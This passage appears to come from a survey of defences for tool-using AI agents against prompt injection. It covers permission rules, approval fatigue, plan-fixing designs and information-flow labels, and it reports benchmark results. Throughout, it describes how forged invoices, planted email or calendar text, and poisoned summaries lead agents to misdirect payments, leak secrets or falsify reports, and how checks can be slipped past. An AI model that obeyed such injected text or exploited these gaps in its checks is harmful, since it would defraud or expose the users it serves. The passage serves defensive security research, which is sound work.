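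The permitted set used for the harm bound has to include everything the judge could release, because an attacker may find a text that fools the judge. This set was very large in Hempel and colleagues' experiments because they wrote no rules that forbade anything outright. They left out such rules so that their results wouldn't depend on having guessed the attacks in advance. A company that uses such a judge should add firm limits that the judge can't override, such as the 5,000 maximum.

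False facts can fool a judge even when nothing instructs it to approve the action. If the user asked the agent to pay an invoice and a forged one looks genuine, paying the forged one matches the task. A judge that reads the run's history, as some auditing systems do, will see the same forged invoice there.

### Human approval

A person asked to approve an action can believe the same false facts as the agent, even though they won't obey an order hidden in a web page. Suppose the invoice agent asks, "Pay 4,900 to our usual supplier, which has changed its bank details?" If the agent learned of the change from a forged email, a person who approves the payment is relying on the attacker's claim.

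Saltzer and Schroeder recommend requiring two keys, held by different parties, for sensitive actions, so that no single deception is enough. Human approval is supposed to be the second key, but if the approver relies on the agent's explanation, one deception is enough to obtain both. Requiring an approval in software doesn't fix this. *Agenra*'s check ensures that an approval exists and uses it up before the tool runs, but it depends on the reviewer having judged correctly.

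People may also stop reading the requests. UT Austin warns that users will click through routine prompts and that prompts fail under fatigue, but gives no measurements. The warning is plausible, since someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to study the next one. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly this happens and how much it depends on the design of the prompt.

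Fatigue is a much stronger reason to limit approval requests than to eliminate them. UT Austin suggests letting the agent read and edit files freely inside the sandbox, where the user can see and undo its changes, but always asking before it publishes code or does anything else with irreversible effects outside the sandbox. With few requests, the user can give each one proper attention.

The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. The check can build the approval screen from the actual tool call and the company's records, so it shows the payee, the amount and a warning that the account isn't on the register. For a change of bank details, the approver can then phone the supplier on the number in the register instead of the one on the invoice.

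## Permission rules on tools, arguments and tasks

Even when every action is checked, someone has to write the rules for the check. Tighter rules stop more attacks but also interfere with more legitimate work. The table lists four rules for the invoice agent, from loosest to tightest, and each rule keeps the limits of those above it.

| Kind of rule | Example | An attack it stops | An attack it admits |
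|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools | The agent may read mail and make payments | Forwarding the mailbox to a stranger | Paying 200,000 into the attacker's account |
| Conditions on arguments | Payments go only to registered suppliers and never exceed 5,000 | That payment of 200,000 | Paying a registered supplier 4,900 when the user only asked for a summary |
| Permission for one task | One payment to Northgate Paper, for the amount on its March invoice | Paying another supplier, or paying Northgate twice | An inflated amount, if the attacker wrote the invoice |
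| Fixed plan | Read that invoice, pay Northgate the amount on it, email the accountant | A note in the invoice that tells the agent to hold the payment | An inflated amount, or a false sentence in the email |

A fixed plan stops the note about holding the payment because ordinary software carries out the planned steps, so the model can't drop one.

Benchmarks can make a list of allowed tools look more protective than it is. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's attack cases by the tool the attacker needs. In 524 cases the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't call for, and in 85 the attacker uses the task's own tool with a different argument, such as another account number. A defence called Tool Filter has a model choose the tools for a task and removes the rest. It cut the attack success rate on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 1.5%, but it did noticeably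 worse on attacks that reuse the task's own tool, which an attacker who knows about the list would choose every time.

### Progent's rule language

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language for rules on tools and arguments. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool, sets conditions on the arguments, and specifies what happens if Progent blocks the call. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, match a text pattern, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". In plain English, the invoice agent's rule would be "allow a payment when the payee is on this list and the amount is at most 5,000".

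Progent handles each proposed call in the same way:

1. It collects the rules for the tool that the agent named.
2. It tries the forbid rules first and blocks the call if one of them applies.
3. It then tries the allow rules and runs the call if one of them applies.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

After a refusal, the agent by default gets a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's request, so it can carry on with the task. A rule can instead end the run or ask the user.

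Progent's rules can't refer to earlier calls. A rule can therefore cap each payment at 5,000, but it can't by itself stop the agent after three payments.

Progent has a model write a policy for each request. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to do whatever an email titled "TODOs for the week" says. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent messages then tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the model may be misled into proposing to add the tool that sends email.

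A solver decides which of these updates need approval. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and Progent applies it at once. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permitted recipient with another therefore counts as an expansion, even though the number of permitted calls stays the same. In the example, the approver should accept the request for the three tools and refuse a request for the email tool if one comes. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

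Narrowing a policy can be unsafe even when the confinement guarantee holds. Suppose the approver has allowed Slack messages to anyone, and a forged tool result then gives the attacker's Slack name as the user's. The model might restrict the rule to that name, and Progent would apply the change without asking, because the old policy already permitted messages to the attacker. The agent could then send Slack messages only to the attacker. An approver should therefore judge an expansion by the worst call it permits, and not count on a later update to tighten it.

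With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. Using the first policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%, and having a person review the first policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. On ASB (Agent Security Bench), which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine tools.

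Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another. They also assume that the user's request is clean, which did not hold for Fei and colleagues' poisoned summaries.

### Permissions drawn from the request

ToolFence tries to settle where each argument may come from before the agent reads anything. A separate model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it has, how many times the agent may use it, and one of three sources for every argument:

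- An attested value must equal the one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A derived value must appear in a particular field of the output of a particular tool, from the current session.
- A free value is up to the agent, because nothing sensitive depends on it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay 100 to a company called BillPay. ToolFence writes a permission for one payment, with the amount and payee both attested. If a planted message leads the agent to propose paying the same amount to Mallory, ordinary software compares the payee with the permission and refuses. The software also reserves the permission's single use before it pays, so the agent can't make the payment twice, and keeps it reserved if the bank never responds.

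Li and colleagues describe the check as a Petri net, a diagram in which each step uses up tokens and produces others. A permission is a token, and only the trusted set-up or an approved request can create one. They keep tool output separate from the permissions, so it can supply a derived value but never create a token.

The derived source is the weak one. If the user writes "pay the bill in this file", ToolFence requires the payee to come from that file, which blocks an account number planted in another message. But ToolFence can't verify that the file is genuine, and a forged invoice is the most obvious attack on an agent that pays invoices.

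Most of ToolFence's protection comes from checking the sources of the arguments. On ASB, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system. The rate rose to 24.0% when Li and colleagues removed this check but kept the permissions.

Li and colleagues also tested how narrowly a permission has to be drawn, using recorded proposals from AgentDojo's banking tasks. A permission that named only the tool accepted 89.3% of the unauthorised proposals. Adding the source of the arguments lowered this to 84.5%, then adding the stage of the task lowered it to 45.2%, and adding a limit on the number of uses lowered it to 6.0%. Every version accepted all the legitimate proposals. The two large drops are weak evidence about real attackers, because the researchers had added proposals that used a permission at the wrong stage or after it had run out. The few unauthorised proposals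 that got past all four limits came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) puts the permissions in a short-lived record called an intent certificate. The certificate identifies the request, the user and the session, and includes a confidence score and an expiry time. It also lists the classes of action that the request justifies (such as read, create, delete or export), the records those actions may touch, and limits on their effects. A certificate can only narrow what the company's standing rules allow, so even a bad one never gives the agent more permissions than those rules do.

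If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate permits reading and summarising, and the agent doesn't see the export tool. If the user asks to enter an expense of 23.50, the agent can't enter 2,350. When a user says "find the duplicates, show them to me and delete the one I approve", the system issues one certificate for finding and showing the duplicates, then waits until the user has picked a record before issuing a second for deleting it.

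Models are bad at filling in these certificates. Zhu and Wang tested three open models, which named the right class of action in 73% to 85% of cases but got the exact records right in only 18% to 58%. A certificate that specifies "create" but leaves out the amount will allow the entry of 2,350.

In complete runs with the same models, 40 of 198 attacked or ambiguous trials ended with an unsafe draft, an action that went beyond the request and was waiting for approval. None of the 40 took effect. The certificates contributed little to that result, because the gateway underneath them turns risky actions into drafts anyway. In a separate scripted test of 176 tasks, the gateway let no unsafe action take effect even without certificates. Zhu and Wang still count the drafts as failures, since a tired reviewer might approve one.

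None of the 108 ordinary trials finished without review. Of these, 36 produced a draft and 67 failed because the model sent a malformed call. A better model would presumably avoid many of those 67 failures, so the result overstates how much the certificates themselves hinder ordinary tasks.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads outside text

ToolFence and Progent still let outside text influence which of the permitted calls the agent makes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe designs that reduce or remove that influence.

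In the action-selector design, the model only translates the user's request into an item from a fixed menu. A customer-service chatbot's menu might let it fetch a link to the last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. An item can also be a template with blanks, such as a prepared database query. The results go to the user and never back to the model, so injected instructions in them can't reach the model, but the model can't use any information in them either. The invoice agent couldn't work this way, because it has to read an invoice to work out what to pay.

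The plan-then-execute design lets the agent use what it reads, but not to choose its next action. A user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before it opens the calendar, the model writes a plan with two calls:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank for now.

The program then runs the plan, and the model fills in the email body from the calendar. Anyone who can send the user a calendar invitation can put an injection there. The injection can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the calls and the recipient were fixed before the model saw it, but it can rewrite the whole body. The boss might then read that the user has cancelled the afternoon's meetings, and the harm depends on what the boss does with the email. For the invoice agent, the model would fill in the payment amount, so an injection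 could change how much is paid.

A more flexible version has the model write a short program instead of a list, so the plan can branch. In either version, the plan is only as trustworthy as the request, which sometimes includes text the user has pasted from elsewhere.

The map-reduce design processes each document separately. The invoice-sending agent described earlier works this way. Its first stage gives a yes-or-no answer for each file, and its second stage acts on those answers. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself, but it can't affect how the agent reads the other files. The second stage has to be safe from whatever the first returns, so either it uses no language model or a program first checks that each answer has a harmless form, such as a number.

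Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications. One of them, an assistant that finds and sorts files on a computer, can use any of these three designs. Another, a software-engineering agent, can't use any of them and needs a separate model without tools to read the untrusted text.

### What tighter checks gained in tests

Aljumaily and colleagues compared four checks of increasing strictness on the same 13 tasks. The agent had 12 tools, ranging from reading files to changing industrial equipment settings. Independently of the checks, a separate program determined whether each executed action went beyond the user's request.

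In the first test, each of four checks was given 33 harmful calls directly, without a model. The first check only lists permitted tools. The second adds simple conditions on arguments, and the third hardens those conditions against disguised values. The fourth permits only what the task needs and adds a rule on where confidential data may go. Many of the 33 calls were the same few attacks written in different ways. For example, a rule that looks for the company's name at the end of a web address may also accept a stranger's longer address with the same ending.

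They then put two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, behind each check, with 156 attacked runs for every combination:

| Check | Harmful calls admitted, out of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| List of tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple conditions on arguments | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened conditions on arguments | 6 | 9% | 22% |
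| Permissions for the task | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest check in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of runs and the larger one in 84%. The low figures in the last row are therefore due to the check rather than the models' resistance to the attack.

Hardening the conditions made no visible difference with real models, because the simple conditions already caught most of the injections in those runs, whose arguments always took the same form. An attacker who varied that form could get more calls through. In the first column, the simple conditions admitted three times as many disguised calls as the hardened ones.

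All the attacks that passed the strictest check were false reports on pressure readings, from the report-writing task mentioned earlier. The smaller model filed two and the larger one filed 12. If the 156 runs were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task had 12, so the larger model apparently filed the false report every time. Its 7.7% rate therefore comes from one task in 13. A set with more report-writing tasks would have given a higher figure, and one with none might have given zero.

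The strictest check did not noticeably reduce the completion of ordinary tasks in these tests. The larger model completed 99% of them with or without it. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the check blocked unauthorised calls that the model otherwise made on its own in 40% of ordinary runs.

A prevention method that combines spotlighting with a classifier did better on the larger model, where it stopped all 156 attacks, including the false reports. It let through 10% on the smaller model, and none of the attacks in these tests were designed to fool the classifier.

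The other results of Aljumaily and colleagues come from a simulated model and a simulated human reviewer. In one simulation, an adaptive attacker made up to 25 attempts and varied the arguments. In the other, the attacker controlled the model completely. The harm score runs from 0 to 10 and averages the worst action in each run:

| Check (simulated results) | Adaptive attacker succeeds | Controlled model succeeds | Harm from a controlled model |
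|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Simple conditions on arguments | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Hardened conditions on arguments | 31% | 62% | 2.92 |
| Permissions for the task | 8% | 23% | 0.69 |

The 0.69 is less reassuring than it looks because the score depends on the tool, regardless of the content. Writing any file counts as 3, whether it is a shopping list or a false pressure report used to run a plant. Aljumaily and colleagues say an operator who considers such reports more dangerous should treat them more strictly.

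Incomplete rules would also raise the harm. With the strictest check, simulated harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being in force, and to 5.32 when that chance was 40%.

In the simulations, human approval was useful only when a check screened requests first. The simulated reviewer caught 90% of bad requests at first and fewer as requests piled up. Without a check, a controlled model that kept asking got a severe action approved in every run. Allowing only one request per run cut this to 17% of runs. With the strictest check, asking a person about severe actions made no difference, because the check had already blocked the harmful ones. Also asking about lesser actions whenever the agent had read untrusted text lowered the harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but required about one request for every two ordinary tasks.

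Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. They wrote all 13 tasks themselves, the attacks on real models were fixed, and the results do not show how frontier models would behave. The judging program counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed some falsified reports. They did not test human approval with a real model. Their simulated model also assumed that stronger attack wording would always work better, but their measurements contradicted this. The 1.5B model obeyed 50% of the time when the attack mildly claimed that the document's owner required the action, and only 4% of the time when it posed as an urgent system notice.

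Zhu and Wang's most important caveat is that the strictest check's permissions are identical to the list the judging program uses, so its near-perfect score is partly built in. A deployed system has to work out those permissions from the user's request, and the models they tested got the exact records wrong in 42% to 82% of cases.

### Tasks that need actions no rule foresaw

People often use an agent because they can't list the steps themselves. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to reply to an email with a file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive and open several files before finding the right one. In another example, a website emails the user a login code and tells the agent to enter it on a second page, so the agent has to follow instructions that didn't come from the user to do its job. A policy written at the start could easily leave out one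 of these steps.

The cost shows up in their measurements. The first three rows use Qwen3-max without attacks, and the last two use Llama-3.3-70B under attack:

| Defence | Benchmark | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Filter | AgentDojo | 66.3% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL, which runs a program written in advance | AgentDojo | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | 66.3% | 64.3% |
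| ToolFence with its first permissions only | ASB | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| ToolFence with permissions added during the task | ASB | 40.1% | 44.3% |

These losses depend a lot on the set-up. CaMeL lost 23 percentage points here, but its developers reported a loss of only seven, from 84% without it to 77% with it, according to figures cited by Aljumaily and colleagues. The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. Progent barely affected utility on AgentDojo, where most requests name their goal clearly, but caused the steep loss on AgentDyn described earlier.

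One response is to let the permissions expand. When the agent needs something its permissions don't cover, ToolFence sends the exact proposal to a separate model, which approves or refuses it. This recovered more than the lost utility, while the attack success rate rose only from 4.8% to 5.1% (last two rows of the table).

The added permissions look riskier against longer attacks. On AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads an injection over several records, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4% on Qwen3-max and from 82.1% to 38.3% on Llama-3.3-70B. Li and colleagues attribute part of the remaining success rate to the reviewing model, which can grant overly broad permissions when the planted records make a harmful action look necessary. The second premise no longer holds for permissions the reviewer grants by relying on those records.

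Asking a person instead has the same weakness if the person sees only the agent's account, and it takes up their time. Only 6% of Progent's updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but the share would probably be much higher on open-ended tasks, where the agent keeps discovering that it needs something new.

Letting an agent's permissions grow is easier to accept under a limit that no approval can raise. Progent supports this through standing rules, which apply to every task and take priority over the task's own policy. A company should write its limit as a forbid rule, because Progent applies the task's policy to any call that the standing rules neither allow nor forbid. A large payment that the standing rules don't mention could therefore still get through. Shi and colleagues claim that the two policies together never allow more than the standing rules alone, but their procedure supports only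 the weaker claim that they never allow anything the standing rules forbid.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply to the objection differently, by giving up on general-purpose agents and asking which useful agents people can secure today. A company could have one agent that pays invoices under tight rules and another that does research and has no access to money. This approach means conceding that the objection is right about general-purpose agents, but many companies would lose little by using specialized ones, since paying invoices is much the same job every month. Specialized agents help less with programming, where the next step often depends on an error message that nobody has seen yet.

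A rule can also allow an action but limit how much money the agent can spend, as the invoice agent's limits on amount and number do. Similarly, an agent that books travel could be allowed to spend up to 500 per trip with any seller, including ones that no rule mentions. Such caps suit money, which is easy to count, but they protect secrets much less, because one permitted email can hold a company's entire customer list.

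## Rules based on where data came from

The same tool call can be legitimate in one run and an attack in another. Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay 4,900 to Northgate Paper. The user may have asked for that payment, or the idea may have come from a stranger's email. The tool, payee and amount are the same in both cases, so a check that looks only at the call has to allow both payments or refuse both.

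To tell them apart, the check needs source labels, which are marks attached to data that record whether it is trusted or secret. The program around the model copies these labels to whatever the agent derives from that data. Researchers often call the marks taint and the general approach information-flow control. Labels also protect secrets, which caps do little to protect.

### Labels and the two rules

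An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft that uses both kinds of label.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. With ⊔ for "combined with":

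- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- readers R₁ ⊔ readers R₂ = R₁ ∩ R₂, the people on both lists

If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one file and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.

The check then enforces two rules:

1. Untrusted data may not decide a consequential action. The agent must have chosen the tool, and every argument that matters, on the basis of trusted data alone.
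2. Secret data may not go to an unauthorised recipient. Everyone who will receive a message must be on the list of readers for its contents.

The second rule limits where the agent can send data, but it doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent. Under the first rule alone, the agent could still send secrets out, but only when trusted text had led it to, so the user presumably wanted them sent.

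### The labels in one run

Suppose the user asks the invoice agent to pay Northgate Paper's March invoice and tell the accountant, who works in the finance team. The labels on the agent's context change as it reads:

| What the agent reads | Integrity of the context | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Northgate's entry in the supplier register | Trusted | Company staff |
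| Northgate's email to the finance team, with the invoice | Untrusted | Finance team |

The agent now proposes the payment, and the first rule blocks it. The rule would do so even if the invoice were genuine, because the label records who could have written the text, and that includes outsiders. The second rule allows a note to the accountant but blocks one to a stranger. It also blocks a thank-you note to Northgate, because the agent would write it after reading a register entry that only staff may see. If the company counts sending email as a consequential action, the first rule blocks the note to the accountant as well.

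The simplest version of labelling is safe but often prevents the agent from doing its job. In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, a plain GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% without checks and 37.5% with them.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

FIDES loses less by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. It works like this:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field. In an email, for example, the sender's address might be trusted and the body untrusted.
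2. If reading a field would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later call. FIDES fills in the hidden value, with its label, just before the check.
4. If something has to read the hidden text, the planner can pass it to a quarantined model, a separate model with no tools. The answer goes into another variable and inherits the label of the text.
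5. The planner can also open a variable and read it, but its own context then takes on the variable's label.

With this design, the invoice agent takes Northgate's account number from the register and never sees the email. The quarantined model extracts the amount, and the planner proposes paying the amount in the variable to the trusted account. The decision to pay and the payee are trusted, but the amount isn't. The company can require a person to confirm the amount, or it can accept untrusted amounts up to 5,000. If it accepts them, whoever wrote the invoice can inflate the amount up to that limit but can't redirect the payment or add a second one.

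The quarantined model can still follow injected instructions. If one of three emails contains an instruction to write an empty summary, the user may get an empty summary. FIDES only ensures that the model's answer keeps its untrusted label and that the planner doesn't read the answer without opening the variable that holds it.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text to choose its next step. For example, if a user asks the agent to create a calendar event when any email requests a meeting, the planner has to know whether one does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then allow a consequential action to depend on the answer, because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. An attacker who controls the hidden text could still choose the answer, and in a long run with fifty such questions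 might choose all fifty.

CaMeL also hides untrusted text in variables. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what tools return during the run, whereas the planner in FIDES can read a variable's contents if it takes on the stricter label.

Hiding text improved the results in three of AgentDojo's four settings. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when there was no attack:

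| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Checks, with FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, which is the difference between the last two rows. The unprotected agent in the first row completed about 84% of tasks on average, while FIDES completed about 50%. Some of that gap arose because GPT-4o often confused the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

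A better model can't recover all of it. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right next step depends on what a tool returns. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES then correctly blocks the payment.

A total of 152 injections succeeded against the plain agent. Hiding text reduced this to 21, and adding the checks reduced it to zero. The zero depends partly on the labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has no such list of future attacks, and an attacker can exploit any field the company wrongly trusts. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successes against the full system, which the researchers reclassified after reading the runs. The cases they reclassified across all the agents included attacks that changed the agent's text without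 changing its actions or leaking anything. A false sentence in a report to the boss could therefore count as a failed attack, even if it was what the attacker wanted.

### Choices as well as copied values

FIDES tracks secrets that the agent copies, but secrets can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose the agent prepares a standard order for paper, then reads the company's confidential bank balance, and sends the order only if the balance is above 50,000. The order contains nothing secret, so it passes the second rule, but a supplier who knows about this condition learns something about the balance from whether the order arrives.

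Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. It requires that if any sequence of calls the agent made is replayed with different secrets in the company's data, everything an outsider can see stays the same. The definition holds the sequence fixed, so it doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of sequence. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover this too, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because the agent could then take hardly any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

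Integrity also depends on what influences an agent's choices. When a planner reads an untrusted email, FIDES labels its next decisions as untrusted too. But in one banking task, the user told the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without opening the untrusted subject line. This broke no rule because the amount had a trusted label. The bank had presumably recorded the amount correctly, but an outsider who sends the user money chooses the amount, and might be able to trigger a password change that way.

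*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests how well FIDES detects influence of this kind. FIDES caught 17 of 40 cases where data affected an action only through a choice, and it raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where the data had no influence. NeuroTaint, the system the paper introduces, caught 37 of the 40 and raised one false alarm in the 140. It did worse than FIDES on 14 control cases with several sources or overlapping topics, where it raised 14 false alarms and FIDES raised nine. NeuroTaint's developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

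### How labels spread during a long run

Labels become a bigger problem the longer an agent works. If the planner reads items with labels ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ, the label of its context is ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, so reading another item can make the label stricter but never looser. An agent that reads one untrusted web page at step 3 of a 200-step job keeps the untrusted label for the other 197 steps. *APPA* (2026) proves that a run's label never relaxes, and that with a finite set of labels it eventually stops changing. By then, the agent may be allowed to do very little. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

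Nobody can determine in general whether a text influenced what a model did later, so *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) assumes that it did. Anything the agent writes after reading untrusted text, including files and stored memories, carries the label until a procedure outside the model clears it. The model can't clear its own output, since an injected instruction could make it do so. Under this rule, one page makes 197 steps suspect, which may seem excessive because the model probably ignored most of the page.

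Labels are easily lost during compaction. FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted by default, while Claude Code and Codex inserted their summaries as user messages in the tests by Fei and colleagues. A developer who combined those two defaults would label a summary as trusted even if it contained a stranger's text. To prevent this, the summary has to inherit the strictest label of everything it replaces, so that compaction doesn't restore any permissions.

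Dividing the work among several agents keeps some of them free of the label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with over 9,000 randomly generated tasks and no language models. Each task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. Certain calls introduce a sensitive label, and any agent that receives labelled data keeps the label from then on. The study measured the share of calls that introduced the label or were made by an agent already carrying it.

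Direct links between agents worked better than passing results through a central coordinator, because the coordinator picks up labels and spreads them. When four of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, the share of labelled calls was about five percentage points higher with a coordinator than in the ideal arrangement, and gaps like this grew as tasks got longer. Using more agents also limited the spread, but it gives the company more links to monitor, from 10 with five fully connected agents to 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped.

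No arrangement eliminated the spread. The simulation probably overstates the damage, though, because it counts every labelled call as a loss, and a real check would allow many of them, such as calls that read another file.

*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced each tool call, so that the program can drop the labels of the others. With the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of runs. Dropping labels did not let any attack call in the test get past an integrity rule. But the labels are only as reliable as the estimate, and attackers would have a reason to look for text that influences the model without appearing to.

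### Asking a person less often

A person can also clear a label or approve a call that the rules would block, so one way to measure how much labels hinder an agent is to count how often it has to ask. Kolluri and colleagues measure the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each. At *k* = 0, this is the share it completes without any approvals.

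They argue that earlier papers made labels look too costly. Those papers compared a protected agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected one that could do anything it liked. Many real products make an unprotected agent ask before every consequential action, and with that requirement the comparison favours labels. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
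|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Label checks, nothing hidden | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA is their own system, built on FIDES. The planner in FIDES isn't shown the rules, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to act. PRUDENTIA shows the planner the rules and its current label. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

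The planner can also ask the user to endorse the hidden text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If no consequential call will follow, the planner can read the text without asking. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent for secrets, because whether the agent should release a secret depends on the situation, and the user can judge that better when approving each call.

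With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated websites, it needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted an unprotected agent. WASP's user tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, which the agent can do without reading anything untrusted, so WASP is the easiest case for a system that hides text.

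The count is useful for a company that would otherwise have someone approve every action. A company that now lets its agent run unsupervised would still notice the lost tasks. The experiments also had no human participants and were run on the assumption that a person would approve harmless calls and stop malicious ones. Endorsement requires more care from that person than approval does, because a user who skims the list of ten jobs and misses a planted eighth item clears it along with the rest. Separate approvals would have shown that item on its own.

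### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most people who connect tools to an agent won't label every field of every email, so there are also simpler rules that apply to the agent as a whole. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three abilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

An attacker can easily trick an agent into sending out private data if the agent can read that data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Vendors promptly fixed most of the product leaks that Willison lists, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. Users who connect tools themselves have no vendor to block it for them, and a single tool may supply all three abilities. One GitHub tool could read issues filed by strangers, open private code, and publish changes.

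The trifecta is a coarse version of the label rules. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues refuse a call only if the context is untrusted, the contents are secret and at least one recipient is not authorised to read them. This is the trifecta applied to a single message. Willison applies it to everything the agent could do, which rules out many harmless runs but needs no labels.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. The rule also follows a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser. Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) quotes that guideline,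 which allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta uses an email assistant as an example. Its developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders (dropping A), run it in a test environment without real data (dropping B), or require a person to check any email to an untrusted recipient before it is sent (dropping C).

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only the theft of data. He objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", since an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. This reply answers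 the objection, but it requires the developer to work out in advance which systems are sensitive.

Long-running agents cause another difficulty because the rule applies to a session. Meta allows an agent to research the web first and then gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. But anything it read on the web is still in its context. An injection could make the agent alter or delete internal files unless the developer disables those actions too. The injection could also make the agent save a private detail in its memory, which a later session that can communicate could leak. Starting with an empty context doesn't help if the agent then loads its old notes.

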